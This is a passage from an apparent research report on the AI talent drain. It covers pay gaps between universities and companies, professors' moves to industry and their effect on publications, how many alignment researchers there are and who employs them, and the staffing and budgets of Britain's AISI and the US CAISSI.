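| Top 10% | 2021 | 517 | 186 | 2.8 |
| Average, men | 2001–2010 | 120 | 99 | 1.2 |
| Average, men | 2011–2021 | 158 | 93 | 1.7 |
| Average, women | 2001–2010 | 88 | 79 | 1.1 |
| Average, women | 2011–2021 | 113 | 77 | 1.5 |

The annual pay gap between industry and universities grew from $294,000 to about $1.55 million at the top 1 percent. For the average man it grew from $21,000 to $65,000, so the gap at the top is now about 24 times as large. Only around 225 of the 22,500 AI researchers in industry were in the top 1 percent. Keeping an ordinary researcher is therefore a much smaller problem for a university than keeping a top one.

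The pay gap at the top also grew by about 400 percent in AI, compared with 75 percent among scientists in all fields. A general squeeze on university salaries would have affected every field, so most of the extra growth must come from something particular to AI. Universities hardly raised their top salaries in response. The salary needed to be in the top tenth of academics rose by about 1 percent in twenty years, while the equivalent in industry more than doubled.

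However, these figures compare different people. A professor at the top of the academic pay scale might not reach the top of a company's pay scale. The academic averages include PhD students and adjuncts, which makes the gap look larger than it is for professors. But the company figures leave out unexercised stock options, so they understate pay at the top.

Following people who changed jobs gives a better idea of what a typical researcher gains. Three years after moving to industry, AI researchers earned 63 percent more than they would have if their pay had grown like that of academics who changed universities. For scientists in all fields, the difference was 23 percent. Few of the AI researchers who moved to industry were stars. They had been earning about $57,000 a year, compared with about $90,000 for those who moved between universities, if the averages behind the estimate are quarterly,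 as they appear to be. Many were probably postdocs or PhD students. The moves took place between 2004 and 2018, so the gain may be larger now.

### Offers in 2025 and 2026

Evidence on pay since 2021 comes mostly from news reports about individual offers. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) reports that by June 2025, companies were offering new PhDs in AI-related fields high six-figure and sometimes seven-figure salaries. Meta then began hiring for a new laboratory. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a reported offer of $250 million over four years to one researcher. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts the largest packages at $300 million over four years, but *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money* reports that Meta disputes that figure.

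An offer of $250 million over four years comes to $62.5 million a year. Adjusted for inflation, that is more than 20 times the salary that put someone in the top 1 percent of industry researchers in 2021.

Such offers are a poor measure of the pay gap between universities and companies. The person offered $250 million had co-founded a start-up, and Meta recruited heavily from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that many of Meta's recruits had PhDs from universities such as MIT and Stanford but had since worked or interned at companies with large AI research programmes. Part of the money also replaced shares that people gave up by leaving their previous employer, which a professor would usually not have.

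Smaller offers probably matter more to universities. Fortune (January 2026) described cash packages in the high six and seven figures that Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were reportedly using to attract and keep leading researchers. An $800,000 package would be about three times the salary that put an academic in the top tenth in 2021, adjusted for inflation.

Some researchers also had reasons to move soon. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported in August that some wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a possible stock-market listing, while others expected AI to automate more of their work and weaken their bargaining power. But leading researchers also told Axios that they cared about computing power, influence over what a company builds, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. When Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined Google DeepMind, she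 said she needed the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research requires, according to 宁.

Several well-known professors left universities for AI companies in 2026. 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* relays a list from The Information, a technology news site. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on academic leave in March. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said departures had risen sharply and expected most colleagues on leave to stay in industry.

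AI companies have also begun to recruit outside computer science. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, announced a move to OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics. Two professors at Stanford's business school, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones, are away this year, and the school's dean worries about losing faculty to AI companies (*Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*, The News International, 2026).

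Lists of famous names can understate how many researchers leave academia. A rough count by The Atlantic found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to 宁. If 3.4 percent of 12,000 AI academics leave each year, as in Akcigit and colleagues' latest data, that is about 400 people a year. Most of them are young and never appear in the news.

These offers and moves all predate the fall in AI share prices that began in October 2026, so they cannot show whether the fall has changed hiring or pay. Lower share prices would reduce the value of packages made up mainly of shares more than that of cash salaries, and could make it less attractive to join a company before it lists on the stock market.

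### Who leaves

AI academics under 40 leave for industry about six times as often as older ones. The share of the younger group who left each year rose from 4.4 percent in 2010 to 6.6 percent in 2021, according to Akcigit and colleagues, while the share among those aged 40 or over rose from 0.8 to 1.1 percent. About 70 percent of all who left stayed in industry over the next five years.

The figure for younger people includes many PhD students taking their first job at a company, so the figure for older people is probably a better guide to how often established professors leave. Not all who leave join AI companies. Health care was a common destination for people over 45.

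After 2017, the rate at which young researchers moved to large, long-established companies rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent a year, while the rate for other employers stayed at 2.6 percent. Akcigit and colleagues link the increase to Google's publication that year of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because such companies had the data and computing power to exploit it. But they define long-established companies as those at least 20 years old, and Google turned 20 in 2018, so some of the increase could come from Google moving into that category.

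The people who leave also seem to be strong researchers. Miserocchi and colleagues found that academics who published an AI paper in a given year were about 0.8 percentage points more likely to work for one of six big technology companies the next year, a large difference given that only 0.6 percent of academics made such a move in a typical year. The shift from tenure-track jobs to these companies was slightly sharper among PhDs from the top 50 computer science departments than among others.

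People who already want to work for a company could simply be more likely to have a strong publication record. The comparison of accepted and rejected conference authors helps to rule this out, because editors' decisions are partly down to chance. When another leading conference had papers reviewed twice in 2014, one editor rejected 60 percent of the papers the other accepted, according to Miserocchi and colleagues. Their comparison is imperfect because the accepted papers still had slightly higher average scores after reweighting, at 6.5 against 6.2 out of 10.

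Most of the effect of having a paper accepted came from people early in their careers. Acceptance raised the chance of joining one of the six companies by an average of 5.7 percentage points for students and postdocs, but by only about 1.7 points for people who already had academic jobs. Companies seem to use publications mainly to find people before they settle into university careers.

Acceptance also affected men and women differently. It made male students and postdocs about 9 percentage points more likely to work for one of the six companies three years later. It had no such lasting effect on women, but it made them about 7 percentage points more likely to have a tenure-track job a year or two later. The comparison included only 728 women, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the payroll data show a similar pattern. Women's share of AI researchers rose from 16 to 29 percent in academia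 but only from 19 to 23 percent in industry.

### What people produce after a move

Akcigit and colleagues found that three years after moving to industry, researchers wrote 65 percent fewer papers a year and obtained 530 percent more patents, relative to academics who changed universities. Before the move, the researchers averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year, so the changes amount to about 1.4 fewer papers a year and about one more patent every three years.

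The estimate that people patent six times as much after a move is also much less certain than the estimate for papers. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from an increase of about 120 percent to one of about 1,700 percent. The interval for papers runs from a fall of 57 percent to one of 71 percent, so we can be confident that people publish much less after they move.

Many AI researchers who leave academia stop producing a public record of their research. Before the move, 65 percent published at least one paper in a given year and 4 percent obtained a patent. The move lowered the share publishing by 30 percentage points and raised the share patenting by 6. If nothing else changed, fewer than half would publish or patent anything in a given year after moving. These estimates cover only people who stayed outside academia for at least four years, so they don't apply to a professor who spends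 two years at a company and then returns.

The share of AI academics with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9 percent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 percent in 2017–2021, while it hardly changed among scientists in general. The true figures are probably higher, because payroll records leave out most consulting. Miserocchi and colleagues cite research by Yue suggesting that professors can keep producing high-quality work while collaborating with companies.

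### Where the estimate of 1,050 missing papers comes from

Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who moved to one of the six big companies with people who took tenure-track jobs, following both groups for five years before and after the move. They estimate that five years after the move, those at the companies were each publishing 0.099 fewer AI papers a year, and 0.183 fewer papers in other areas of computing, than if their output had changed like the tenure-track group's. These gaps equal 46 and 65 percent of their earlier output.

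The totals come from applying such losses to everyone who moved. Miserocchi and colleagues do not spell out the calculation, but their totals of 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 others both imply about 10,700 movers:

0.099 × 10,700 ≈ 1,060 AI papers a year

0.183 × 10,700 ≈ 1,960 other papers a year

The loss per person looks small because the data cover only papers at 89 computing conferences. The total fall of 57 percent is close to Akcigit and colleagues' 65 percent, although the two studies use different records and comparison groups. Individual researchers therefore very likely publish far less after they move.

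The total is much less certain than the loss per person. Besides the possible errors in the trends before a move, the calculation may count some papers more than once. Papers in the conference experiment averaged about five authors, and if two people who moved would have written a paper together, the total counts it as two missing papers. Sometimes a mover's former colleagues will have written the paper anyway. Conferences also have limited space, so another researcher's paper may have taken the missing one's place.

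Other omissions make the estimate too low. The six companies are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft, so the estimate excludes people who went to OpenAI or Anthropic. It also excludes the many authors whom Miserocchi and colleagues could not match to a CV. They began with almost 900,000 names and ended with about 150,000 usable careers. The estimate also leaves out papers that a professor's future students would have written.

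### Students whose professors left

A professor who leaves also stops training people, and the effects may take years to appear. According to a summary by Miserocchi and colleagues, Gofman and Jin found in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024) that when technology companies hired AI professors away, students went on to create fewer start-ups.

This is some of the best evidence that departures harm people other than the employer, but start-ups are only one measure of what students learn. A student who joins a large company instead of founding a start-up may have learned just as much. Public research could also suffer a serious loss when a student who would have become a professor doesn't, even if the number of start-ups stays the same.

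Gonzalez, the Berkeley professor, described an ideal cycle in which academics spend time in industry and bring what they learn back to their students. But he said it would be very hard to give up a company's computing power and return to working with graduate students who have little equipment. Before Koyejo left for Meta, a doctoral student in his Stanford group developed Marin 32B, an AI model that anyone can download. It was unclear whether Koyejo would continue to teach.

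### Do fewer papers mean less public benefit?

Before they moved to the six companies, only about 26 percent of researchers published anything in a given year that was cited within three years. Miserocchi and colleagues found that this share had fallen by 11 percentage points five years after the move. The chance of publishing an AI paper among the most cited tenth rose from 0.8 to about 1.2 percent a year, but the chance of publishing such a paper in other areas of computing fell from 1.5 to about 1.1 percent.

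Companies may produce more influential AI papers because they have more computing power, or because they publish only their best work. A famous employer may also attract readers. Färber and Tampakis, cited by Miserocchi and colleagues, found that AI research with industry co-authors received more attention online. Citations therefore can't show how much of the improvement is due to better science.

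Novelty may be a better guide to what universities lose. In *Private Sector Is Hoarding AI Researchers* (2025), Jurowetzki and co-authors found that academics produced less novel work after moving to industry, as Akcigit and colleagues report. Liang and colleagues (2024) found that academic AI researchers were more likely to produce novel work, while industry researchers' work attracted more citations. These findings fit Aghion and colleagues' argument that companies neglect side branches of research. If they do, the public could lose some important discoveries even while the average company paper has more influence.

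The missing papers are also spread unevenly across subjects. People who moved to the six companies published 87 percent less in a group of subjects that includes computer security, privacy and the study of how people use computers. With about 10,700 movers, that would be roughly 400 fewer papers a year. The group also includes computational biology and data visualisation, so not all of these papers would have been about the risks of technology. But Miserocchi and colleagues also found declines in robotics and software engineering, and they argue that the public is losing independent work on whether new systems are safe and reliable.

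A security expert inside a company can fix a flaw directly, which may protect more people than a paper about it would. But someone outside the company who can tell whether it has fixed the flaw is harder to replace, so a fall in published security research could matter even if total security work rises.

Counting papers also leaves out AI models. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), documented companies' growing dominance of both the resources for AI research and its results. According to figures that 宁 relays, academic laboratories working alone developed about 65 percent of large machine-learning models in the early 2010s, but less than 10 percent by the 2020s. A widely used model may benefit millions of people, but if its developer publishes little about it, researchers elsewhere may be unable to check how it works or build on its methods.

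Companies can also do research of great public value. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins and won some of its creators a Nobel Prize. But a company can also decide when to move its scientists off such work. Over the past year, Google DeepMind moved most of the AlphaFold paper's original authors to other work, and almost a quarter of the full-time core authors left Google, according to a Financial Times report. Google's Pushmeet Kohli replied that the science team had widened its work rather than changed direction. University scientists can abandon a subject too, but usually by their own choice.

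Independence is an especially awkward issue for research on AI's effects on society. Between May and July 2026, Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors, from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia, who study AI's effect on jobs. Tiku reported that their research for the companies would be aimed at decision-makers in government and business, and that some observers worried corporate backing could distort it. Governments will be getting advice on how to respond to AI from people whose employers sell it, although the three may publish as much as before, with better data than any university could offer them.

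## Who does alignment research and who employs them

Independence matters even more in alignment research because companies employ many of the people who check whether the companies' models are safe. Estimates of how many they employ differ by a factor of four.

### How many safety researchers there are

The equivalent of about 1,100 full-time people were working on AI safety in 2025, according to a tally cited in *Safety Research & Resources*. About 600 did technical research, and the others worked on policy, governance or advocacy. The tally's compiler used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations that focus on AI safety, then estimated from their websites how many people worked on it.

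| Employer | Technical safety researchers, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits, small companies and independent researchers | 350 | 56% |
| Universities | 130 | 21% |
| Large AI developers | 90 | 15% |
| Governments | 50 | 8% |

Anthropic had 40 of these researchers, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, while AISI had about 50. The numbers for individual organisations are unreliable. Apart Research, a nonprofit, appears on the list twice. The list counts 10 people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. The list also omits many Chinese groups, and academics who work on safety but don't call it that. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours counts "several thousand people" working on major AI risks when it includes more staff at universities and developers.

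Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 staff, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. The 2025 tally has only 85 at the first three companies, and xAI reportedly has two or three. Most of the known difference is at OpenAI, where the tally has 15 people and the later reports have about 200.

The two counts probably cover different jobs, though OpenAI could also have hired many safety staff between them. The lower count is close to a figure from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He told Fortune (2024) that about 16 people there still worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people at most tasks. The higher count may include staff who test products for misuse or write rules for users. Olson's definition of a safety role is not public.

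Using Olson's number for those companies instead of the tally's raises developers' share of technical safety researchers from 15 percent to about 42 percent. That estimate is probably too high, because it applies a broad definition to developers and a narrow one to everyone else. On either count, most safety researchers work outside the frontier developers, whereas most AI researchers work in industry.

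### Safety teams and the companies around them

OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 during 2026, according to the blog post *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (Intelligibberish, 2026). Keeping the same proportion of safety staff would have meant increasing their number from 200 to about 355. The company said it would hire mainly for product development, engineering, research and sales, and it had disbanded its Mission Alignment team a month earlier.

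In July, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, and the company put safety and research under one new vice-president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The merger makes safety staff harder to count. Researchers who build safety into a model from the start may do more good than a separate team that inspects it at the end, but they answer to a manager who has to get the model finished.

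Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year as of January 2026, according to Ryan Kidd in the *Cognitive Revolution* podcast episode "Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community". Kidd co-directs MATS, a nonprofit that trains new safety researchers by pairing them with experienced mentors. Alignment's share of Anthropic's staff was rising unless the whole company was growing at least as fast.

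Kidd estimated that the whole safety field was growing by about 25 percent a year, which would add around 155 technical researchers to the 620 or so in the 2025 tally. If Anthropic grew from 40 researchers to 120, it would account for about half of that increase. The nonprofit FAR AI was also expanding, doubling each year.

Chinese companies have started hiring too. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, set up an alignment team in its AI research unit and was recruiting 10 researchers for it in China, the United States and elsewhere, according to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Launches Global Hiring Drive for AI Safety Experts* (2026). Ten is a small number for a company of that size, but some well-known safety nonprofits have a total staff of ten, according to the tally.

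### Where newly trained researchers go

MATS had trained 446 people by January 2026, and Kidd said that 80 percent of them had gone on to permanent work in AI safety, a figure that includes some independent researchers who live on grants. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) gives a similar result from the program's 2024 survey, in which 78 percent of 72 respondents were working on alignment or on methods for controlling AI systems.

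Only 46 percent of alumni answered that survey, and people who have left the field have less reason to reply. If none of the alumni who didn't answer worked on alignment, the true share was 36 percent. It was probably much closer to the 78 percent found among respondents, since many people who stayed in the field would also have been too busy to reply.

Finding a permanent job in safety research can take a while. Among a small group who finished an extended MATS programme in 2024, 61 percent were working full-time on safety within five months. A third of the group were doing independent research, only 6 percent had joined a technical safety organisation, and 17 percent had not found work. Most had hoped to join a frontier developer, but MATS knew of no clear case of anyone with that plan succeeding. Neither developers nor nonprofits were hiring many of these graduates, so nonprofits were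 not losing them to better offers from developers.

It is unclear how many MATS alumni eventually join developers. MATS surveyed 123 of them in the third quarter of 2025, but its results list most of them at both a safety organisation and a "frontier lab", so the categories must overlap or contain a mistake.

The 80 percent figure also doesn't measure how many people MATS brought into the field. Most participants apply because they already want to work on safety, and some would have entered the field without the programme. In the 2024 survey, 10 percent of alumni told MATS that the programme had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months. Kidd has pointed out that many rejected applicants are skilled researchers or engineers who can't find a better way into the field.

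MATS could now better measure its effect on people's careers. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and roughly the top 600 by score reached the final stage. Applicants just above and just below that cutoff should be very similar, so comparing their careers a few years later would be close to a natural experiment.

### What developers and nonprofits pay

Kidd's rough figures suggest that safety researchers at frontier developers earn as much as other researchers there. A junior software engineer might earn about $350,000 a year, and Kidd guessed that mid-level and senior staff make more than $1 million, even on safety teams. Kidd had no private data and didn't separate salary from shares.

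Nonprofits have no shares to give, and their salaries vary a lot. Kidd says METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, pays more than $300,000 for most jobs. FAR AI's research scientists get about $100,000 to $170,000, though Kidd thought this might have gone up. MATS says it gives trainees a $15,000 stipend for 12 weeks, along with housing, meals and a computing budget.

A junior researcher might therefore give up about $50,000 a year by choosing METR over a developer, but about $200,000 by choosing FAR AI. For a senior researcher, the loss could be several times larger, especially if the developer's shares rise in value. According to the theory of talent drains, public employers in this situation lose their ablest people first. A well-funded nonprofit can nearly match developers' pay for new staff, as METR does, but one that pays what FAR AI does would need to double its salary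 budget to do the same.

### Whether a move to a developer is a loss

The main argument for joining a developer is access to models that nobody outside can study. Safety methods also have to work inside the system that produces those models. A method that makes a model less likely to give dangerous answers is of little use if it also makes the model worse at writing code. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in late 2025 and concluded that this kind of work cannot be studied outside the companies.

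Some jobs also give researchers direct influence over a product. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety research, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models and the document that sets out how they should behave, a job no nonprofit could offer. At the funder, however, he had led a team that aimed to publish its reasoning about AI in enough detail for a sceptical outsider to check. Carlsmith (2025) writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that this work covered how soon powerful AI might arrive and how it might cause a catastrophe. Researchers can study those questions without access to secret models, and it helps if they have no stake in a company.

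Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, made the opposite case in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). He accepted that insiders have far more information and resources, but argued that their work is not doing enough to slow a dangerous race and can conflict with the company's main aim of making the next model easier to release. Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and was openly recruiting for it at the time.

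The two sides disagree partly about how much influence insiders have. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that elite researchers were leading a rebellion within frontier companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers who are hard to replace should have some power over their employer. But employees who would never leave have little leverage, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, described colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and simply tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

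Computing power is a weaker reason to join than it may seem. MATS gives each participant a computing budget of up to $12,000, and Kidd said most spend much less and hardly anyone needs more. However, these are short projects by people early in their careers. Testing a new way of training the largest models would require far more than $12,000, but much alignment research can be done with less.

A nonprofit's loss depends on who leaves. Suppose a senior researcher who supervises five junior ones at a nonprofit joins a developer and supervises ten new people there. If the nonprofit can't replace the senior researcher and has to end the project, safety research as a whole has grown from six people to eleven, but independent research has lost all six. Ten is a realistic number, since Kidd said that managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people each and that one on Anthropic's alignment team had 18.

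Industry hiring may have drawn alignment research away from New York University. Sam Bowman led an alignment group of about five people there. It closed in 2024, and Bowman now works at Anthropic. The head of METR listed from memory 30 Anthropic employees, including Bowman, who had worked on technical safety before they joined. Nine came from universities or nonprofits, and the other 21 came from safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Most of the people listed therefore did not come directly from public-interest research, although someone who replied to the list thought Anthropic had still badly reduced the supply of people for technical safety work.

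Losing nine people is serious if nonprofits have few others who could do the same work, and nonprofits do seem to have trouble filling senior posts. MATS was trying to fill more than 40 jobs in a year, including chief operating officer and head of personnel, according to its *Recruiting Lead*. But it was hiring mainly to double in size, so the vacancies don't show that developers had taken its leaders.

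The argument against joining an AI developer is most convincing for independent inspection, because a company can fund excellent alignment research but can't provide an outside opinion of itself. Several proposed laws would have independent auditors assess frontier developers, and one in Massachusetts would give them early access to models. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reported that too few people have the right skills to staff such a system, and that training them may take longer than many expect. Research on how to train a production model safely, though, is probably best done inside a developer, because a researcher elsewhere can't do it at all.

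### Moves between safety and capability work

Few people who train in safety programmes seem to have joined the teams that make AI more powerful so far, though some people worry about this. Of 647 people who had taken part in nine fellowships, including MATS, about 30 (4.5 percent) were working at frontier developers outside the safety teams. The count was quick and relied on AI tools and personal judgement, and it would miss anyone on a safety team whose work mainly improves the product.

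People also move into safety work from other parts of AI. According to MATS's interviews, developers fill many of the jobs that build safety methods into their models with engineers they already employ, because these engineers know the company's systems. Bengio spent decades making AI more capable before turning to its risks after ChatGPT came out. In such cases, the boom has trained people who later work on safety.

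It is often hard to classify a job as either alignment research or product work. A model that follows instructions more reliably is safer in some ways and also easier to sell. Carlsmith's new job, for example, could count as alignment research or as product design. A researcher can therefore drift from one kind of work to the other without changing jobs, and staffing records would not show the shift.

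### People who left for other reasons

Pay does not explain several of the best-known departures. Kokotajlo said that about 30 people at OpenAI worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence before 2024, and that almost half of them left that year as they individually gave up on a company that was turning towards products. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the control of superhuman AI, complained on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic because of fears that AI could cause human extinction.

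OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026), the company said an internal investigation found they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers dispute the circumstances and warn that their dismissal could discourage colleagues from raising concerns or working with independent experts. In either case, they did not leave for a better offer, so it would be a mistake to count them as part of a talent drain.

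But the boom affects where such people go next. Leike went to Anthropic, where he helps lead alignment research. So did Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's work on how models should respond to users in emotional distress (The Decoder, *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*). Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, found that Anthropic was winning the competition for engineers in general. A researcher who is unhappy with one developer can move to another that seems more careful and keep a similar salary and access. Without that choice, more of these researchers might have joined a nonprofit or left the field.

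### More applicants and more money

The boom has also brought many people to safety research. Kidd said applications to MATS were growing by 40 to 70 percent a year, and applications to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, by about 370 percent. Part of the growth comes from advertising. Public attention to AI risk has risen as well, and it surged after Coxon's resignation.

Jobs have not kept up with applicants. If applicants increase by 50 percent a year and jobs by 25 percent, applicants per job rise by 20 percent a year, or by nearly three-quarters in three years. The summer 2026 MATS programme made about 120 offers to its 2,200 applicants, a rate of 5 or 6 percent, compared with the acceptance rate of about 15 percent that Kidd had given in earlier years. Even so, research fellowships of all kinds were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number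 of people the whole field employed a year earlier.

Funding is growing, and some of it comes from outside AI companies. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero in October 2026, according to Bengio. That would pay more than 650 researchers $300,000 each for a year, about as many as work in the entire technical field, though LawZero will presumably spend much of the money on computing. MATS relies on philanthropic funders such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose main donors made their fortune from Facebook.

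Donations from AI wealth could become much larger. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026, and some of its staff are expected to give money to organisations that oversee AI. Gifts worth 1 percent of the company's value would total $3.8 billion. Paying each of the 1,100 people in the 2025 tally $300,000 a year would cost $330 million annually, so the gifts could cover the field's salaries for more than eleven years. This is only an illustration, since shares can lose value and people may give less than they intend.

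Donations from Anthropic's staff would also create a conflict of interest, because a nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models would depend on donors whose wealth depends on Anthropic doing well. The nonprofit might keep its researchers because it could pay them properly, but still lose some of the independence that made it valuable.

### Senior researchers are the scarcest input

Safety organisations most lack senior people who can supervise others, according to MATS's interviews. Even organisations with money to hire junior researchers often don't, because each supervisor can guide only a few before the work suffers. These organisations look for people who need little help, and they rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust. Hiring managers also told Kidd that they had the money and the need to hire but could not find good enough applicants.

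Job adverts support this. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* found that few of 69 vacancies at safety organisations were open to people early in their careers. Only 11 gave a minimum number of years of experience, with a median of four. The share of early-career jobs at Anthropic was almost the same, which suggests that developers have not solved the problem by paying more.

Money may be scarcer than these interviews imply. Organisations that failed to get funding have no hiring managers to interview. A nonprofit that can't find a senior researcher for $150,000 might find one for $500,000. To the nonprofit this looks like a shortage of people, but a large enough donation would end it. If every nonprofit raised its offers, part of the money would go to higher pay rather than more researchers, as Goolsbee found with government research spending.

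AI systems that write code and run experiments are making senior people even more valuable. Some teams at frontier developers told MATS in interviews that the way they work had completely changed in three years. Experienced engineers got more out of the new tools because they noticed when the AI had designed something badly, while junior ones often accepted poor code that someone later had to rewrite. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to run experiments and more people who can choose good questions and judge the answers. AI agents have improved a lot since those interviews, so the change may come sooner.

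AI agents could ease the shortage for a while. A senior researcher with several of them may no longer need five junior colleagues, and a small nonprofit could do the work of a much larger one. But most senior safety researchers learned to judge research by doing junior work. If organisations stop hiring beginners, they will have fewer people to promote in five or ten years. In 1980, computing departments similarly feared they would run out of teachers. The people MATS interviewed already thought three months was often too short to tell whether a trainee could work independently.

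## Staffing the government bodies that test and regulate AI

Governments also need senior researchers to check what companies' AI models can do. AISI does this work in Britain. Its US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that began as the US AI Safety Institute and was until recently called CAISI. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the European Union's rules on AI models.

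Testing a model well takes a lot of skilled labour. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes the steps. Someone first has to write tests that resemble a real danger, such as the model helping a person build a biological weapon. Testers then run the model with different tools and instructions, because it may fail with one set-up and succeed with another. Finally, they read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by trying every possible answer, or failed only because the question was faulty.

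### AISI

The AI Security Institute's website lists funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, not counting its policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported roughly 100 employees in May, which may cover only the technical staff. Both numbers are well above the roughly 50 safety researchers in the 2025 tally, though that tally probably used a narrower definition.

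Most AISI job offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year including a technical allowance, according to an advert copied on Jobs Radar. Paying 100 technical staff the maximum would cost £14.5 million, or 22 percent of AISI's budget, before pensions. The rest of the budget has to cover other staff, computing and research grants, but AISI could probably afford to pay its best people more. Its salaries are low mainly because of government pay limits.

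The New York Times called recruitment a challenge and reported that many of AISI's staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government despite the lower pay. Both accounts fit the theory that some researchers will give up a great deal of money for public work. Xander Davies, for example, joined AISI after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. At 25, he leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards.

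Some staff call their time at AISI a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't plan to stay permanently. AISI therefore has to keep finding people willing to work for less than AI developers offer, and the pay gap grows whenever developers raise their offers.

Overwork is another threat. The Financial Times reported on burnout at AISI in September 2026, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff, whom they consider the institute's most important asset. Burnout and pay are hard to separate as reasons for leaving, since an exhausted researcher may also have an offer of several times their salary. Each departure leaves more work for those who remain, as happened in computing departments around 1980.

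So far, AISI seems to have kept its ability to do difficult work. By May it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. In April, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access, and it released its findings six days later.

AISI's biggest weakness may be its limited access to AI companies' models and methods, which more staff would not fix. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and companies don't tell it how they train their best models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days.

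### CAISSI

CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. IFP puts CAISSI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, which includes part of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years.

IFP estimates that CAISSI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks of it. About $52 million of this is for four kinds of work:

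- building tests and standards ($24.6 million)
- running tests and following developments in AI ($13.7 million)
- sharing findings and working with industry and other countries ($10.2 million)
- bringing AI experts into government ($3.5 million)

The remaining $32 million is for managers, support staff, overheads, computing and outside contracts. IFP also estimates that a limited version would cost $26 million, which would run basic tests but do little with industry or foreign partners.

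IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in salary ($195,200) and overheads. The table uses that figure to show roughly how many people each budget could support if CAISSI spent nothing on computing or contracts.

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | People it could support |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's maximum for 2026 | 28 |
| $15 million | The same, plus half of the loan | 42 |
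| $20 million | House bill, for each year from 2027 to 2032 | 57 |
| $26 million | IFP's limited version | 74 |
| $27 million | The president's request for 2027 | 77 |
| $84 million | IFP's full version | 240 |
| $100 million | Proposed amendment to the House bill | 285 |

The House figures come from Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise less money than the president had requested, and Congress would still have to approve the funds separately. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much CAISSI needs. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISSI could hire.

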